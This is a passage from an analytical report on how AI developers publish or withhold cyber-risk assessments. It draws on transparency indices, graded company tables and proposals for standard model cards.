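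The two companies also used the statement to argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That may be true, but it is a claim about policy, and both companies have an interest in continuing their research. The government's involvement makes it more likely that the weaknesses are real. It doesn't provide an independent account of them, because the companies had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when.

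Partial secrecy can also cause problems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had unsettled markets. The government had referred to the discoveries on 2 December, three days before the companies confirmed them. By then the public knew that someone had made a discovery, so Dye's argument for staying silent no longer applied, and readers could imagine the worst.

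Companies can reduce this problem by marking what they leave out. The contents list of one Anthropic risk report includes the entry "Appendix redacted". Readers cannot tell what the appendix covers, but they know it exists and can ask a regulator or auditor to look at it. They cannot do this when a company leaves out a failed test without saying so.

### Who publishes cyber levels

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most detailed public record on cyber risk. They define risk levels, say where they place particular models and describe many of the tests. Google DeepMind also has a cyber threshold, and Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the early warning for that threshold but had not reached it. Meta included cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks in its 2025 framework.

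The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a wider comparison, covering nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table shows the grades for the two areas most closely related to publishing risk levels.

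| Developer | Published safety framework | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | B− | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | B− | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No | F | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | D | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | D− | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D− | F (0.47) |
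| Mistral | No full framework | F | D− | F (0.33) |

The three leaders got better grades for sharing information than for assessing risk. One would expect this gap if publishing takes less effort than improving the tests, though the experts may have been stricter about risk assessment. The index has no separate grade for cyber risk, and the experts chose their own weights. The institute stopped collecting evidence before OpenAI published any warning about Astra, so the index does not cover how the company handled that case.

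The Future of Life Institute wants the grades to create reputational pressure that offsets the commercial rewards for neglecting safety. Any effect has been uneven. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute also found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

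xAI shows that a company can publish a framework and still tell readers little. The experts found large gaps in its tests of dangerous abilities, and nothing that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A developer that reports a risk level under such a framework makes no commitment by doing so, and readers have less reason to rely on it.

None of the three leading Chinese developers in the index had published a safety framework. The institute attributed their grades largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own efforts. It did find Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers, and credited Alibaba with disclosing more about its models' tendency to misbehave. As Dye's argument predicts, outsiders cannot tell whether the three companies' silence on cyber levels means they have not run the tests, report results only to officials, or have results they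 would rather not publish.

However, outsiders can download and test many of these companies' models after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. Outsiders have much less evidence about a closed developer's models if it publishes no results.

A warning published weeks after launch misses the period when journalists and customers give a model the most attention, and it can't influence their first decisions about the model. In 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as experimental, about three weeks before it published the model card. xAI published its card for Grok 4 about six weeks after launch.

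### What the transparency scores measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* assesses disclosure more broadly. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including training data, computing power, risks and the effects of models after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them.

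The average could have fallen even if companies had not become more secretive, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators more demanding and added companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. The scores also refer to older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so they are better evidence of companies' general disclosure habits than of how they handled the cyber warnings of 2026.

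Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports for the transparency index. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic. Anthropic had led an index of safety practices but did not submit its own report for this one. A company can be open about dangerous capabilities while disclosing much less about its training data.

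The researchers noticed that five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored near the middle. They suggested that these companies publish enough to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to publish more. Stanford HAI puts more weight on each company's own choices, since incentives common to the whole industry cannot explain scores ranging from 14 to 95. The two explanations are reasonably compatible. Incentives may discourage large developers from scoring very high or very low, but companies still have a lot of room to choose how much they disclose.

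### What developers usually leave out

OpenAI's first account of Astra left out the number of attempts, as developers' reports of striking results often do. That number can change what a success means. A model with a 5% chance of breaking into a browser on each attempt has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. A headline about one break-in would then be true, but it would describe the model's best result rather than its usual one.

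OpenAI also gave no pass mark for Astra's safeguards, and the Future of Life Institute found that developers' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. A company without a fixed threshold can adapt to surprises, but under commercial pressure it can also decide that almost any result is good enough.

The lack of a common format makes omissions harder to notice. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic used system cards to report safety tests of their models, while most of Meta's 22 system cards explained how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see. Microsoft published similar information in "transparency notes", and Google in model cards. Readers comparing these companies first have to work out which documents cover the same things.

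Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work for the software company Red Hat, propose a standard card that gives every known safety hazard its own identification number, as is done for software flaws, and records fixes under the same number. A company could still leave a hazard out at the start. But once a hazard had a number, readers could notice if a later card omitted it and ask why.

### What the record can show about motive

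The record can show that a company had a motive to exaggerate or conceal something, and sometimes that its statement was incomplete, but it rarely shows why the company wrote what it did. A developer that fears a model and one that wants publicity could both publish the same warning, restrict the same functions and offer the same defensive product.

The timing of a warning is poor evidence of a commercial motive, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both launching products and preparing to sell shares throughout the summer. Critics would have a stronger case if they could show that a company issued a warning early to help a sale, or delayed a warning to protect a sale.

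A disclosure that hurts the company is better evidence of honesty if the company could have kept the matter quiet, for instance because nobody outside knew about it. OpenAI reported Astra's simulated attacks on outside software before AISI did, which may have been candour. But OpenAI also had reason to expect that AISI would publish, and staying silent would have looked worse once it did.

Outside tests supported much of what OpenAI and Anthropic had said about their models' hacking skills, which is evidence against the claim that the companies invented the danger. The tests do not show whether the companies chose to emphasise the danger for commercial reasons, since a company can tell the truth because it helps sales.

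Published warnings are also a biased sample. Outsiders see the warnings a developer publishes but seldom learn about the tests it did not run or the warnings it drafted and dropped. Subpoenas and reports from employees could fill part of this gap, though one leaked document would not show how often a company skips tests or drops warnings.
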